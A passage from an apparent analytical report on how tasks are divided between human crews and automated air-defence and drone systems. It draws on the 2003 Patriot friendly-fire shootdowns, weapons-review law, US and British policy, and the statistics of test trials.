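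Douer and Meyer apply the model to a simple weapon that classifies objects as targets or not. A person with some independent information makes the final decision. They assume that one object in five is a target. When the machine is more than twice as good as the person at telling targets from other objects, the person's share falls below 20%, and when it is more than three times as good, the share is close to zero. If both are equally good and fairly accurate, the share is between 40% and 60%. The share rises when the person and the designers disagree strongly about how bad different mistakes would be, because the person then has reason to depart from the machine's advice.

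These figures assume an ideal operator who knows exactly how good the machine is and uses all the information rationally. A low score therefore does not always indicate neglect, since a sensible person relies heavily on a machine that is much better than he is. Douer and Meyer conclude that requiring a person in the loop does not guarantee that the person matters, and their calculation supports this without assuming that people are biased or careless. Automation bias makes the problem worse by leading people to rely on machines more than their performance justifies.

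In their example, approval and veto receive the same score because the person has the same information in both and can always override the machine. But the model leaves out time. If the countdown ends before the operator has finished checking a track, a battery that needs approval does not fire, while a battery that launches unless vetoed does.

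## Checking the allocation against the pace of events

An allocation can meet the first three requirements and still fail because events arrive too fast or in an awkward order. The fourth requirement, that the division of work support the dynamics of the job, covers such failures. The function allocation form can't show them because it has no column for time.

### How events upset a division of work

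Functions that look separate on the form can depend on each other, which engineers call coupling. In an airliner, for example, a pilot can raise or lower the nose by hand while an automatic throttle sets the engine power. But pitch and speed affect each other, so the pilot has to correct the pitch whenever the throttle changes the speed. Similarly, if the battery's radar also has to guide interceptors in flight, every launch takes radar time away from searching, and the tracks on the operator's display update less often when he has the most to check.

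Machines can also fail abruptly, whereas a tired operator usually slows down gradually. Engineers call software brittle when it works well up to its boundary conditions but produces nonsense just beyond them. Drawing on more than 35 years of work with the US Army's Patriot air-defence system, Hawley (2017) writes in *Patriot Wars* that people who have been watching a machine are slow to notice trouble and to take over. The chief of the Army's air-defence artillery described the crews' problem to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

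Procedures help crews remember steps and act consistently, but software that enforces a fixed sequence can stop people from adapting to a situation its designers did not foresee. If the battery's software makes the operator close one track before opening the next, he cannot compare two aircraft flying together. People respond to such restrictions by working around them or switching the machine off.

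Designers can let the allocation change, as it does in the battery when the commander switches to automatic mode. This reduces the crew's workload in a raid but makes the work less predictable, because the same action can have different effects before and after the switch. The more often the allocation changes, and the more the software changes it unprompted, the harder it is for everyone to know who is doing what. Limiting the system to a few rehearsed modes, which only a named person can select, reduces that confusion but makes the system somewhat less flexible.

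### Two Patriot shootdowns in 2003

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a US Army Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado over Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF's board of inquiry.

The battery's crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. The Patriot computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals, and the display showed it coming straight at them. The battery sent out an identification signal, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and received no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide. They fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed. (Cummings's figure of ten seconds to veto a Patriot engagement may refer to the computer's countdown, but the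 board's figure is the one for this incident.)

The board found that the Tornado's identification system had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display. It also found that the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were much too broad, because programmers had based them on missiles from all over the world rather than on those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado met these criteria when it began its descent to its airbase at the speed and height that the published procedure required. Following the procedure could therefore lead the battery to classify an aircraft as a missile, a connection nobody had made when writing it. The board thought that the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed, if the battery's crew had waited.

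The crew had very little other information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach their battalion headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio. They had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. They had trained to react quickly and trust the system, but had not studied false alarms in any depth.

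On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet near Karbala in Iraq, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes the summary that US Central Command released 20 months later. One battery mistook the Hornet for a missile and told the command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later a second battery detected the aircraft and concluded that it was a missile heading for the battery. The sites' reports seemed to confirm each other, which made everyone more confident, and the command centre ordered the batteries to launch two missiles. The summary did not explain how operators had mistaken an aircraft for a much faster missile.

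Hawley, whose laboratory studied both incidents for the Army, gives a different account. After the loss of the Tornado, some units kept their launchers on standby so that the system could stay in automatic mode without firing. On 2 April, radar interference caused the system to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready. He only wanted to prepare, but because the system was in automatic mode, the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor's seeker found the Hornet while searching for the reported missile.

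| | Tornado, according to the Ministry of Defence | Hornet, according to Central Command in The Washington Post | Hornet, according to Hawley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | The computer, whose finding the crew accepted | Operators at two batteries and the command centre | The computer, misled by interference |
| Decision to fire | Battery crew | Command centre | Nobody intended it; a launcher fired when it became ready |
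| Time to decide | About one minute | Not stated | Not stated |
| What people could see | A missile symbol and no identification reply | Reports that seemed to confirm one another | A ballistic missile track |

The two accounts of the order to fire may describe the same event, since an order to make the launchers ready had the effect of an order to fire. The false track is harder to reconcile with the official version. In an earlier article, *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), Hawley himself wrote that the system had misclassified the Hornet as a ballistic missile. His later version explains what Central Command did not, but it should count as an expert's reconstruction rather than an established finding.

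### Which requirements failed

In the Tornado case, neither the computer nor the crew met the first requirement. The computer could not reliably tell a landing aircraft from an anti-radiation missile, and the crew lacked the information and training to correct it. The third requirement was not met either, because the missing equipment and codes deprived the crew of the teamwork on which the allocation depended. Nothing in the board's summary suggests that the crew had too many tasks, so the second requirement may well have been met.

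The fourth failed because the crew's doctrine was to fire early, while the evidence that would have cleared the Tornado was likely to arrive late. In the Hornet case, on Central Command's account, the main failure was in teamwork, because three sites treated each other's mistakes as independent evidence. On Hawley's account, a change in the allocation caused the shot. Keeping launchers on standby was a workaround that gave crews a second look, but it also meant that a routine order to prepare could set off a launch.

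The Defense Science Board (2005) examined the Patriot's performance for the Pentagon and warned that the data were often insufficient to establish exact causes. It criticised the system's largely automatic operation, which suits a heavy missile attack but not this war. In 30 days, Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. At that ratio, if a classifier caught every missile and wrongly flagged one sortie in 4,500, about half of its missile identifications would be wrong.

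Researchers disagree about the deeper cause. Hawley's team blamed automation bias among the crews, but traced it to years of decisions by designers, trainers and commanders. *Machine Failing* (2024) puts more weight on a disconnect between the Army's users and the contractors who wrote the software. The RAF board's findings partly support both explanations, since they include bad criteria in the computer and poor training. Automation bias seems a slightly unfair description of the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, who had almost nothing to check the machine against. Central Command also concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

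The Army later added a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement. It does what standby was meant to do, without the same hidden risk. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar mistakes still occurred in operational tests, especially when events departed from the script.

The problem extends beyond the Patriot. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two US Navy jets over the Red Sea within about a minute. It destroyed one, whose crew ejected. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that investigators found the incident entirely avoidable and that the captain had "low situational awareness". The investigators blamed rushed training, failed equipment and established patterns of miscommunication.

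### When the link fails

The missing radio equipment in Kuwait was part of a wider weakness. The Defense Science Board found that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone", because air-defence systems did not share their tracks as people had assumed. A former Pentagon testing director, quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), said that tests as far back as the early 1990s had exposed communications problems in identifying friendly aircraft.

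A remote operator depends even more on communications, since losing the link removes him from the team. Such losses have become routine in the war in Ukraine, where both sides jam the radio links between drones and their pilots. A drone can also lose its signal when it descends behind buildings or hills. One remedy is to fly the drone on a long fibre-optic cable, which jamming does not affect. Another is software that keeps the drone heading for the pilot's chosen target after the signal is lost.

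These remedies divide the tasks differently. With the cable, the pilot can identify the target and call off the attack until the last moment. With the tracking software, he still chooses the target, but nobody can stop the drone if an ambulance pulls up beside it. If designers also let the drone search for a new target when it loses the first one, the enemy's jammer can turn it into an autonomous weapon. The Pentagon's 2012 directive tried to prevent this by barring semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles from engaging targets that no authorised operator had selected, even when communications fail.

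The battery's designers need a similar rule for when the link between the operator and the launch computer is cut. If the battery stops firing, an enemy can disable it by jamming the link. If it switches to automatic mode, an enemy can use jamming to remove the operator from firing decisions near a civil air route, and might do so just before sending decoys. As a compromise, the battery could finish engagements that a person has already approved and start no new ones, unless the commander has authorised a short period of automatic fire in advance.

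### Limits on time and area

The facts that make an attack lawful can change between activation and impact. The duty to cancel an attack when it becomes apparent that the target is civilian assumes that someone can learn of the change and act on it. If nobody can reach the weapon, its users have to rely on limits they set beforehand.

People disagree about whether such limits are enough. As Devitt reports, the ICRC called in 2021 for effective human supervision, with timely intervention and deactivation. Wood (2026) argues that people can control a weapon without watching it if they have restricted where it operates and what it may attack. He compares such a weapon to an office thermostat that its owner can adjust only in the morning. If the owner forgets that a sick colleague is coming and the room gets too cold, the owner still had control of the thermostat and was responsible for the failure.

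Wood's thermostat comparison is useful for assigning responsibility, because it leaves the blame with the person who set the limits. It is less useful for preventing harm, since the colleague is cold no matter who is to blame. Protecting civilians requires limits tight enough that few relevant facts can change within them, and the thermostat example shows how easily someone can overlook a relevant fact. Wood also assumes that the people deploying the weapon are trying in good faith to obey the law.

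The longer the battery stays in automatic mode, the more likely the classifier is to wrongly flag an airliner. Suppose 30 airliners an hour cross the area in which the battery may fire, and the classifier wrongly flags 2% of them (both figures are invented). If the commander switches on automatic mode for four minutes, about two airliners will cross, with about a 4% chance that the classifier flags at least one. If she leaves it on for two hours, 60 will cross, and the classifier will flag 1.2 of them on average. Moving the edge of the firing area away from the air route would reduce the risk for either duration.

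The form therefore needs rows for setting the period and the area, watching for changes that make them unsafe, and ending the authorisation. It is safest for the authorisation to expire automatically, so that the battery stops unless the commander renews her decision. The Pentagon's 2023 directive similarly requires autonomous weapons to complete engagements within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions, or else to stop or obtain further input from an operator.

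### A timeline for the battery

The crew-size calculation assumed that the operators start reviewing tracks the moment they appear. In reality they first have to notice the alarm and work out what is happening. Suppose it takes 5 seconds to alert an operator, 15 for him to regain the picture, 20 to review each track and 5 to act on his findings. All these figures are invented. The time a crew needs is then

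time needed = 5 + 15 + (20 × tracks for each operator) + 5

Suppose also that the commander has authorised the operators to approve attacks during a raid without waiting for her, within limits on civilian harm that she set in advance. Twelve tracks appear at once, and the crew has 90 seconds before it is too late to fire.

| Operators | Tracks for each | Time needed | Within 90 seconds? |
|---|---|---|---|
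| 1 | 12 | 265 seconds | No |
| 2 | 6 | 145 seconds | No |
| 3 | 4 | 105 seconds | No |
| 4 | 3 | 85 seconds | Yes |
| 6 | 2 | 65 seconds | Yes |
| 12 | 1 | 45 seconds | Yes |

Three operators miss the deadline by 15 seconds, although they looked just fast enough when the calculation covered only the reviews. Four operators meet it with 5 seconds to spare, but only if each of them acts on all three findings together. If they enter each finding separately, at 5 seconds each, they need 95 seconds and miss the deadline.

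Adding operators can't bring the total below 45 seconds, because each one still has to be alerted, catch up on the situation, review one track and act. If a faster missile leaves only 40 seconds, a crew of any size is too slow. An operator who was already following the situation could skip the first 20 seconds and finish one review in 25, but people are bad at staying that alert through a quiet shift.

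### What to do with 40 seconds

The commander could let the battery fire automatically and give the operators a veto, but on these figures the veto would come five seconds after launch. The operators can still destroy an interceptor in flight. If it flies for 15 seconds, they have 55 seconds in all, enough for one review each. With 12 tracks and four operators, eight tracks would still go unreviewed. The ability to cancel also helps only if someone doubts the target. According to Hawley, an Army board thought the officer in the Hornet case had enough evidence to stop the engagement after launch, and recommended a reprimand. Hawley considered that judgment hindsight. Central Command's spokeswoman had said that no disciplinary action was warranted.

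Another choice is to authorise automatic fire in advance, within strict limits. Devitt compares this to an advance care directive, in which patients decide what treatment they want before they become unable to choose. She suggests slowing fast engagements down in simulation so that people can work through each decision beforehand. Hawley criticises the Patriot but accepts that people could not cope with a large salvo of ballistic missiles without a high level of automation.

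The commander could restrict automatic fire to tracks moving at least twice as fast as any airliner. As the Hornet case shows, this rule protects an aircraft only if the radar track is accurate.

She could also defend a smaller zone. The Defense Science Board noted that a Patriot crew's task in 2003 was harder partly because the coalition wanted to protect large areas and intercept missiles high up. If the battery protects only the port's fuel depot, it can let a missile come closer before firing. At 600 metres a second, another six kilometres of flight gives the crew ten more seconds, or 50 in total, which leaves time for one review (these figures are also invented). But everyone outside the zone is less protected, and the crew has no time for a second shot if the first misses.

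Finally, the battery could hold its fire. The law of war never obliges a commander to shoot, but she also has to protect the people on the base. After the Hornet was lost, the US Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that approval often takes too long against a ballistic missile, so the rule in effect left the Patriot unusable for the rest of the war, though by luck no more missiles came.

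Holding fire makes sense if the missile is heading for an empty stretch of runway, but much less sense if it is heading for the barracks. The commander has to decide before the raid which cases call for holding fire, because she will have no time to do so once it begins.

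## Fixing the allocation in design, legal review and testing

A commander can plan to defend a smaller zone or to limit automatic fire to fast tracks only if engineers have built those options into the battery. The fifth requirement, that the division of work should result from deliberate design decisions, covers these earlier choices by engineers.

### Deciding before the hardware is fixed

Feigh and Pritchett want designers to settle the allocation early because mistakes are harder to correct later. At the start of a project, moving a function from the operator to the classifier means editing a document. Once the manufacturer has built the consoles and the army has trained the crews, the same change may require new displays, new software and another round of tests. Organisations then tend to add a procedure or a training course instead of changing the machine, which gives the crew more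 to remember when they are busy.

According to Hawley, some Patriot units improvised a workaround of this kind in 2003 by keeping their launchers on standby, and the Army only later built a proper setting into the system. Even a well-designed battery needs trained operators, but training can't make up for a console that doesn't display a transponder reply.

A deliberate process starts with several candidate allocations. The battery's operators could identify every track themselves, review the classifier's flags, or veto launches the computer has chosen. The designers model each candidate under the same raids and quiet shifts, choose one, and write it into the specification the manufacturer has to meet. Lawyers then review the design and crews test it. When the software or the way the battery is used changes, the designers repeat the steps.

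A specification can easily omit the allocation, because an equipment contract naturally describes the equipment's performance, such as the radar's range and the interceptor's speed. To preserve the allocation, the contract has to describe the crew's work too. One clause for the battery might require four trained operators to review 12 simultaneous tracks within 85 seconds in at least 95 of 100 trials (the figures are invented). The manufacturer could fairly object that it doesn't control how well the army trains its operators, so the contract could state how much training they will have and require the army to supply ordinary crews for the trials.

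### Eight measures and a simulated cockpit

In *Measuring human-automation function allocation* (2014), Pritchett, Kim and Feigh defined eight measures that designers can use to compare candidate allocations. They applied the measures to Work Models that Compute, a computer simulation of an airliner's cockpit. A companion article, *Modeling human-automation function allocation* (2014), explains that they needed a simulation as well as a table of functions because many important properties of an allocation appear only when the work is under way, especially if the agents' actions are tightly coupled.

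The simulation lists actions, such as controlling the airspeed. Each action reads and changes certain quantities, and the allocation determines whether the pilot or the automation performs it. The simulation adds the teamwork tasks that the allocation creates, such as checking what the autopilot is doing. It then runs the flight, limiting how much the simulated pilot can do at once.

Johnson describes the experiment in *Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies Between Humans and Flight Deck*, the final report of a Georgia Tech project for NASA that ran from 2006 to 2010. It covered an airliner's descent and approach under four allocations: highly automated, mostly automated, mixed and mostly manual. In the mixed allocation, the pilot used both the keypad that programs the flight computer and the panel that sets targets such as height and speed directly.

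The researchers tested each of the four allocations in four scenarios: a normal descent, a late descent, an unexpected change of route and an unexpected tailwind. They also used three patterns of pilot monitoring and three limits on how much work the pilot could handle, for a total of 144 combinations.

| Measure | What the cockpit simulation recorded | A counterpart for the battery |
|---|---|---|
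| Workload | Number and total duration of the pilot's actions, and time spent at the limit | Seconds of review work in a raid |
| Stability of the work environment | How unpredictable the pilot's work was | How often tracks appear without warning |
| Mismatches between responsibility and authority | Extra monitoring that the mismatches caused | Time the operator spends checking findings he answers for |
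| Incoherent allocation | How the functions of each agent fit together in the hierarchy of work | Whether one operator has to switch between identification and repairs |
| Interruptive automation | Interruptions per flight | Messages that cover the screen during a review |
| Boundary conditions | Time spent away from the commanded speed or more than 400 feet off the planned descent, or needing too steep a descent | Time spent under jamming, or with more than 50 aircraft in view |
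| Limits on human adaptation | Differences between the three patterns of monitoring | Whether a hurried crew can safely skip steps |
| Mission performance | Thrust used, time to land, and air traffic restrictions violated | Missiles missed and harmless aircraft attacked |

Pritchett, Kim and Feigh warn that the measures can conflict, so designers need to look at them together. If the battery's operator identifies every track himself, the mismatch over identification disappears but his workload rises sharply. Some measures also miss important differences. In Johnson's report, two different allocations have the same level of coherence, so a designer using that measure alone could not tell them apart.

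The results also depend on how realistic the simulated pilot is. Johnson recommended validating the measures further and modeling the human agent in more detail. A model of a weapon's crew would especially need to include automation bias. If the simulated operator examined every flag with equal care, review mode would look much safer than it is. The designers could simulate the same raid with the careful and the careless reviewer from the earlier example to check whether the allocation still works with the careless one.

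Canellas and Haga relied on the function allocation form in 2016 because they knew of no computer simulation of people working with autonomous weapons. Later published work has covered parts of the problem. For example, Douer and Meyer's 2018 model calculates how much influence a person has over a simple weapon, but it leaves out time. There still seems to be no public simulation that tests several allocations for one weapon in the same attacks and reports all eight measures, though armed forces and manufacturers may have private ones.

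### What a weapons review can examine

A weapons review is a state's legal examination of a new weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states that have joined the Protocol to determine whether using a new weapon would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances". The United States has not joined but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. Canellas and Haga noted that nearly every state that discussed these reviews at the 2016 UN meeting considered them critical to the lawful use of autonomous weapons.

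Reviewing a rifle is fairly simple, because the lawfulness of its use depends mostly on whom the soldier shoots. Reviewing an air-defense battery is harder, because the same radar and missiles might spare nearly every airliner with four operators and a clear display, but might not with one operator and a poor display.

Article 36 allows the lawyer to consider how tasks are divided between people and the weapon, because it covers a new "means or method of warfare" as well as a new weapon, and a method includes the way people use the equipment. She can ask for the function allocation form, the capability statements for the classifier and the operators, the staffing plan, the training course and the results of crew tests. She can also examine the rules for switching to automatic mode, including who may do so and when the authorisation expires.

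The reviewer's approval should cover the crew and the conditions of use as well as the hardware. In an invented example, she might approve automatic mode only with at least four operators on duty, for no longer than ten minutes at a time, and outside a set distance from any civil air route. If the army later cuts the crew to two, the approval would no longer cover the battery, even if the hardware hasn't changed.

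The legal review cannot establish that a particular attack will be lawful, because whether the expected harm to a village is excessive depends on the drone, the village and the day. The commander must make that judgement, and the lawyer can check whether the commander will have the information and time to do so. Outsiders can seldom check the lawyer's work, because the Protocol does not prescribe a review procedure or oblige states to publish their findings.

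### The American and British rules

The main American rules are in Directive 3000.09. As of March 2026, the Pentagon had last updated the directive in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered a new version within 90 days and a review every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. The deadline fell in early September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it, so the 2023 rules may already be out of date or may soon be.

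The directive's central rule is that a weapon's design must let its users exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Firlej and Taeihagh explain that the United States avoids the word "control" because it could imply that a person has to direct the weapon constantly. The directive concentrates on the design stage and requires rigorous checks of hardware and software, realistic tests, and training and procedures for the crew. It also provides for direct human involvement by requiring a weapon to stop or request input when it cannot complete an engagement as intended.

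The 2023 version of the Department of Defense directive also requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons before development begins and again before the armed forces receive them. It exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend a base against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they do not target people. The battery would probably qualify in automatic mode, and so might a Patriot defending its own base. The exemption makes sense because these weapons are old and have a narrow purpose. But Patriot crews shot down friendly aircraft while doing this kind of defensive work, so the record is not evidence that supervised air defence needs less scrutiny. Exempt weapons must still meet the directive's rules on design and testing.

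Britain has joined the Protocol, so it must carry out Article 36 reviews. In its 2022 policy on AI, the British Ministry of Defence also required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. People can be involved by supervising the weapon in real time or by setting limits beforehand. The policy also includes general principles on responsibility, understanding and reliability.

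The two sets of rules cover the five requirements unevenly:

| Requirement | US directive (2023) | British policy (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent can perform each function | Realistic tests, including against an enemy who adapts; training for operators | AI must be demonstrably reliable |
| Each agent can carry its whole workload | No explicit test | No explicit test |
| The teamwork is reasonable | Displays that trained operators can readily understand; clear procedures | People must understand the system and its outputs, and designers must provide the means |
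| The division supports the pace of the work | Engagements within an intended time and area; otherwise stop or ask | Supervision or preset limits, depending on the context |
| The division results from deliberate design | Reviews before development and fielding; new tests after changes | Defined means of human control throughout the system's life |

Neither text requires designers to compare alternative allocations or sets a test for total workload. A careless reviewer could therefore approve a battery that gives one operator 12 tracks in 90 seconds under either text, since each part works and the operator understands his display. A demanding tester could still catch the fault under the American rule on realistic tests, but only by running a full-size raid with a crew of the planned size.

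The directive's definitions are also in dispute. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating them instead. CSIS wants the definition to treat the chain of software from sensor to shooter as a weapon system in its own right. This would suit function allocation well, because when different contractors supply a battery's radar, classifier and launcher, reviewing each product separately could miss how an error passes from one to the next.

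Congress may also add rules. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported a Senate committee's approval of such rules in July. But by mid-November the Senate had not taken up the annual defence authorisation bill, through which Congress usually passes them, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

### When the software or the use changes

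An approval applies to the battery as it was when reviewed. If engineers retrain the classifier to catch more small drones, they may also make it worse at recognising charter planes, and they won't know until they test it again. The American directive requires new tests after changes to a system, including those that result from machine learning.

Another Pentagon policy encourages faster reviews. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum on weapons against drones, which are among the battery's targets. According to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, lawyers should generally finish their reviews within ten days of receiving the necessary information. The armed services may not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates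 a new risk. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that the Pentagon issued a corrected copy in November.

Ten days may be enough for a lawyer to read a complete file, but it is not enough to organise tests with crews, so it matters greatly whether the "necessary information" includes the results of those tests. The memorandum has good reasons behind it, because a base without defences is also in danger and repeating an identical test wastes time. Its standard for a finished weapon is also sensible. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, delivering a system counts as success only if operators can use it lawfully and safely, with the right personnel, permissions and training.

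It is difficult to decide what counts as a material change. Officials must use test results that another service has already obtained to speed up approvals for commanders facing the same threat. If those tests took place in a desert with no civil traffic, they are weak evidence of how the battery at the port would perform, even though the drones are identical. An armed force that takes allocation seriously would treat a smaller crew, a new air route or a retrained classifier as a material change.

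A change in who starts an attack matters even more. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, covers a targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026. The doctrine describes future systems in which AI "initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas people initiate the actions now. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. If the battery's classifier started attacks instead of advising the operator, its code could stay the same, but on the invented figures, the two thirds of its flags that are wrong on a quiet day would then start attacks.

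### Certifying the target and the weapon

Cummings would put most of the human effort into approvals that people give before an attack. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, she proposes replacing meaningful human control with "meaningful human certification" at two layers. At the strategic layer, a senior decision-maker certifies that a target is legitimate and states the conditions under which it remains so. At the design layer, the manufacturer and the armed force must prove that the weapon can identify and engage such a target better than people can.

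For targets that move or appear suddenly, she wants proof that the weapon is "significantly better than humans in similar circumstances". It must identify the target more accurately, respond better to unexpected events and follow the rules of engagement more reliably. In 2019 she expected that no weapon relying on machine learning for vision would pass this test soon. She argues that if one ever did, armed forces would be obliged to use it.

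Cummings would also end the US policy of indemnifying weapons manufacturers against accidents on the battlefield. This would help fill the empty entries for design work in the battery's form, because the company that built the classifier would be responsible for some of the classifier's mistakes.

Certification lets people make the hard decisions when they have time to consult lawyers and argue with one another, which is an advantage over a ten-second veto. The strategic layer suits an attack on a bridge that planners chose a week earlier. It suits the battery less well, because nobody knows in advance which missiles will arrive, so the commander can certify only a class of tracks. Cummings writes mainly about offensive weapons and accepts that defensive ones sometimes have to launch faster than a person can react.

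Before anyone can apply the standard of doing better than people, it must specify, among other things, which people. A machine could do better than the ill-equipped Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado and still be unsafe. A better comparison is with the best team that the armed force could feasibly put in the field, because the law requires feasible precautions. That team may well include the machine. In the earlier invented example, the classifier would attack 19.8 harmless tracks alone and 4.0 with a careful reviewer. If an unaided operator would attack 30 (also invented), the classifier does better than a person, but using it alone is still a worse choice than using it with the reviewer.

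The result also depends on the mix of easy and hard cases. Suppose the machine makes mistakes in 1% of routine cases and 40% of unusual ones, while people make mistakes in 3% and 10% (all figures are invented):

| Share of unusual cases | Machine's overall error rate | People's overall error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.95% | 3.35% |
| 10% | 4.9% | 3.7% |

The machine performs better than the people in the first comparison and worse in the second only because the mix of cases has changed. A manufacturer could therefore pass the test by choosing an easy mix, so the certifying authority should set the mix and publish the results for each kind of case.

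Cummings does not say how much better the weapon has to be. "Significantly" could mean only that the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and with enough trials even a tiny difference meets that test. A lower error rate can also lead to more harm if it encourages armed forces to attack more often. A weapon that makes half as many mistakes per attack but is used in ten times as many attacks makes five times as many mistakes in total.

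She acknowledges that nobody has solved certification for weapons or self-driving cars, and that engineers cannot predict when a vision system will misidentify something. The international standards she wants manufacturers to meet do not exist yet. Her proposal describes well what a certificate should cover, but these gaps remain, so an armed force could not issue one today for a weapon that learns from examples.

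### How many trials a proof needs

Part of the difficulty is arithmetic. Suppose the battery's team wrongly attacks a harmless aircraft with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent, so that the result of one does not affect another. The chance of n trials without a mistake is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

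(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When p is small, the solution is close to

p = 3 / n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A hundred clean trials therefore show only that the failure rate is probably below 3%. To show that it is below 1 in 1,000, the testers need about 3,000 clean trials. Any failure raises the number:

| Failures during the test | Trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
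| 0 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | about 4,740 |
| 2 | about 6,300 |
| 3 | about 7,750 |

A system can easily fail this test even though it meets the standard. If its true rate is 1 in 2,000, half the maximum allowed, the chance of 3,000 clean trials is only about 22%. Manufacturers who want to be fairly sure of passing have to build a system much better than the standard requires or pay for a longer test.

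One mistake in 1,000 is also a lax standard for air defence. If each of the roughly 41,000 coalition sorties that the Defense Science Board counted in 2003 had carried that risk, Patriot batteries would have attacked about 41 friendly aircraft. Showing a rate below 1 in 41,000 would take about 123,000 trials without a mistake.

Proving that a machine does better than people takes longer still, because the testers have to measure the people too. If people make one mistake in 1,000 cases and the machine one in 2,000, a test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference needs about 37,000 trials of each. If the rates are 10% and 5%, about 340 trials of each are enough. Testers therefore need far fewer trials to compare people and machines on hard cases, where both make frequent mistakes, than on ordinary ones.

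A classifier can work through 37,000 recorded tracks without anyone present, but a crew cannot. At ten minutes for each trial (an invented figure), even 3,000 trials would take a crew 500 hours. In review mode there is a shortcut, because the battery attacks only tracks that the classifier has flagged. The chance of a wrong attack is then

chance of a false flag × chance that the crew approves it

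If a large test shows that the classifier flags 2% of harmless tracks, the crew must approve fewer than 5% of those false flags to keep the combined error rate below 1 in 1,000. By the same rule, a test in which the crew rejects all 60 of 60 false flags would be enough to show this. The testers have to use tracks that the classifier actually flagged by mistake, because the features that caused the error may also mislead the operator.

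Such trials show how often the team fails but not always why. In *Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation*, a briefing for the Pentagon's testing office, Wojton, Vickers and colleagues (2021) argue that mission outcomes alone will not expose a team's weaknesses, and that testers should also measure what the team is capable of and how its members interact. For example, a crew might spare every airliner in a test only because one operator happened to shout a warning across the room. That crew would get a perfect score but could fail when that operator was absent.

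### Why field conditions weaken the inference

The 3/n rule applies only if the trials resemble the cases the battery will meet in service. If the test tracks include no charter planes of the type missing from the classifier's training data, 3,000 trials without a failure provide no evidence of how the battery will treat them. Suppose one in 50 flights near the port is of that type, and the battery attacks them all in automatic mode. The true failure rate is then at least 2%, or 20 times the 0.1% limit the test seemed to establish.

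An enemy makes this problem worse by looking for the conditions in which the battery fails. For example, an attacker can fly a drone along the civil air route or jam the radar just before a raid. The American directive partly addresses this by requiring tests against an adapting enemy, though testers can try only the tricks they have thought of.

Trials with the same crew are not independent either. If an operator has misunderstood what a symbol means, he will make the same mistake again and again, and an unusually good operator will make the whole battery look safe. Statisticians can estimate how many independent trials a test is really worth with the formula

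effective trials = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

where m is the number of trials for each crew and r measures how similar one crew's results are to each other, from zero for no similarity to one for identical results. With 30 crews, 100 trials each and r = 0.05 (invented figures), 3,000 trials are worth only about 504. The upper bound rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 168. Using more crews with fewer trials each would give a stronger result for the same number of trials.

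Crews also behave differently when they know someone is testing them. In a trial with a false flag every few minutes, the operator expects to find mistakes. After three weeks of quiet night shifts he may not, in which case the trial will understate how often he approves false flags in service. Testers could insert occasional simulated tracks into ordinary shifts, provided the launch computer cannot fire at them.

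The battery's designers can keep collecting evidence after it enters service. If 30 airliners an hour crossed the area, as in the earlier invented example, the classifier would sort more than 3,000 harmless tracks in five days without the battery firing at anything. Many of these would be the same scheduled flights, so they would count as fewer than 3,000 independent trials, and they would not show how the classifier performs under jamming. But they would come from the air route that crosses the battery's area, and a rise in false flags after a software update would show up quickly.

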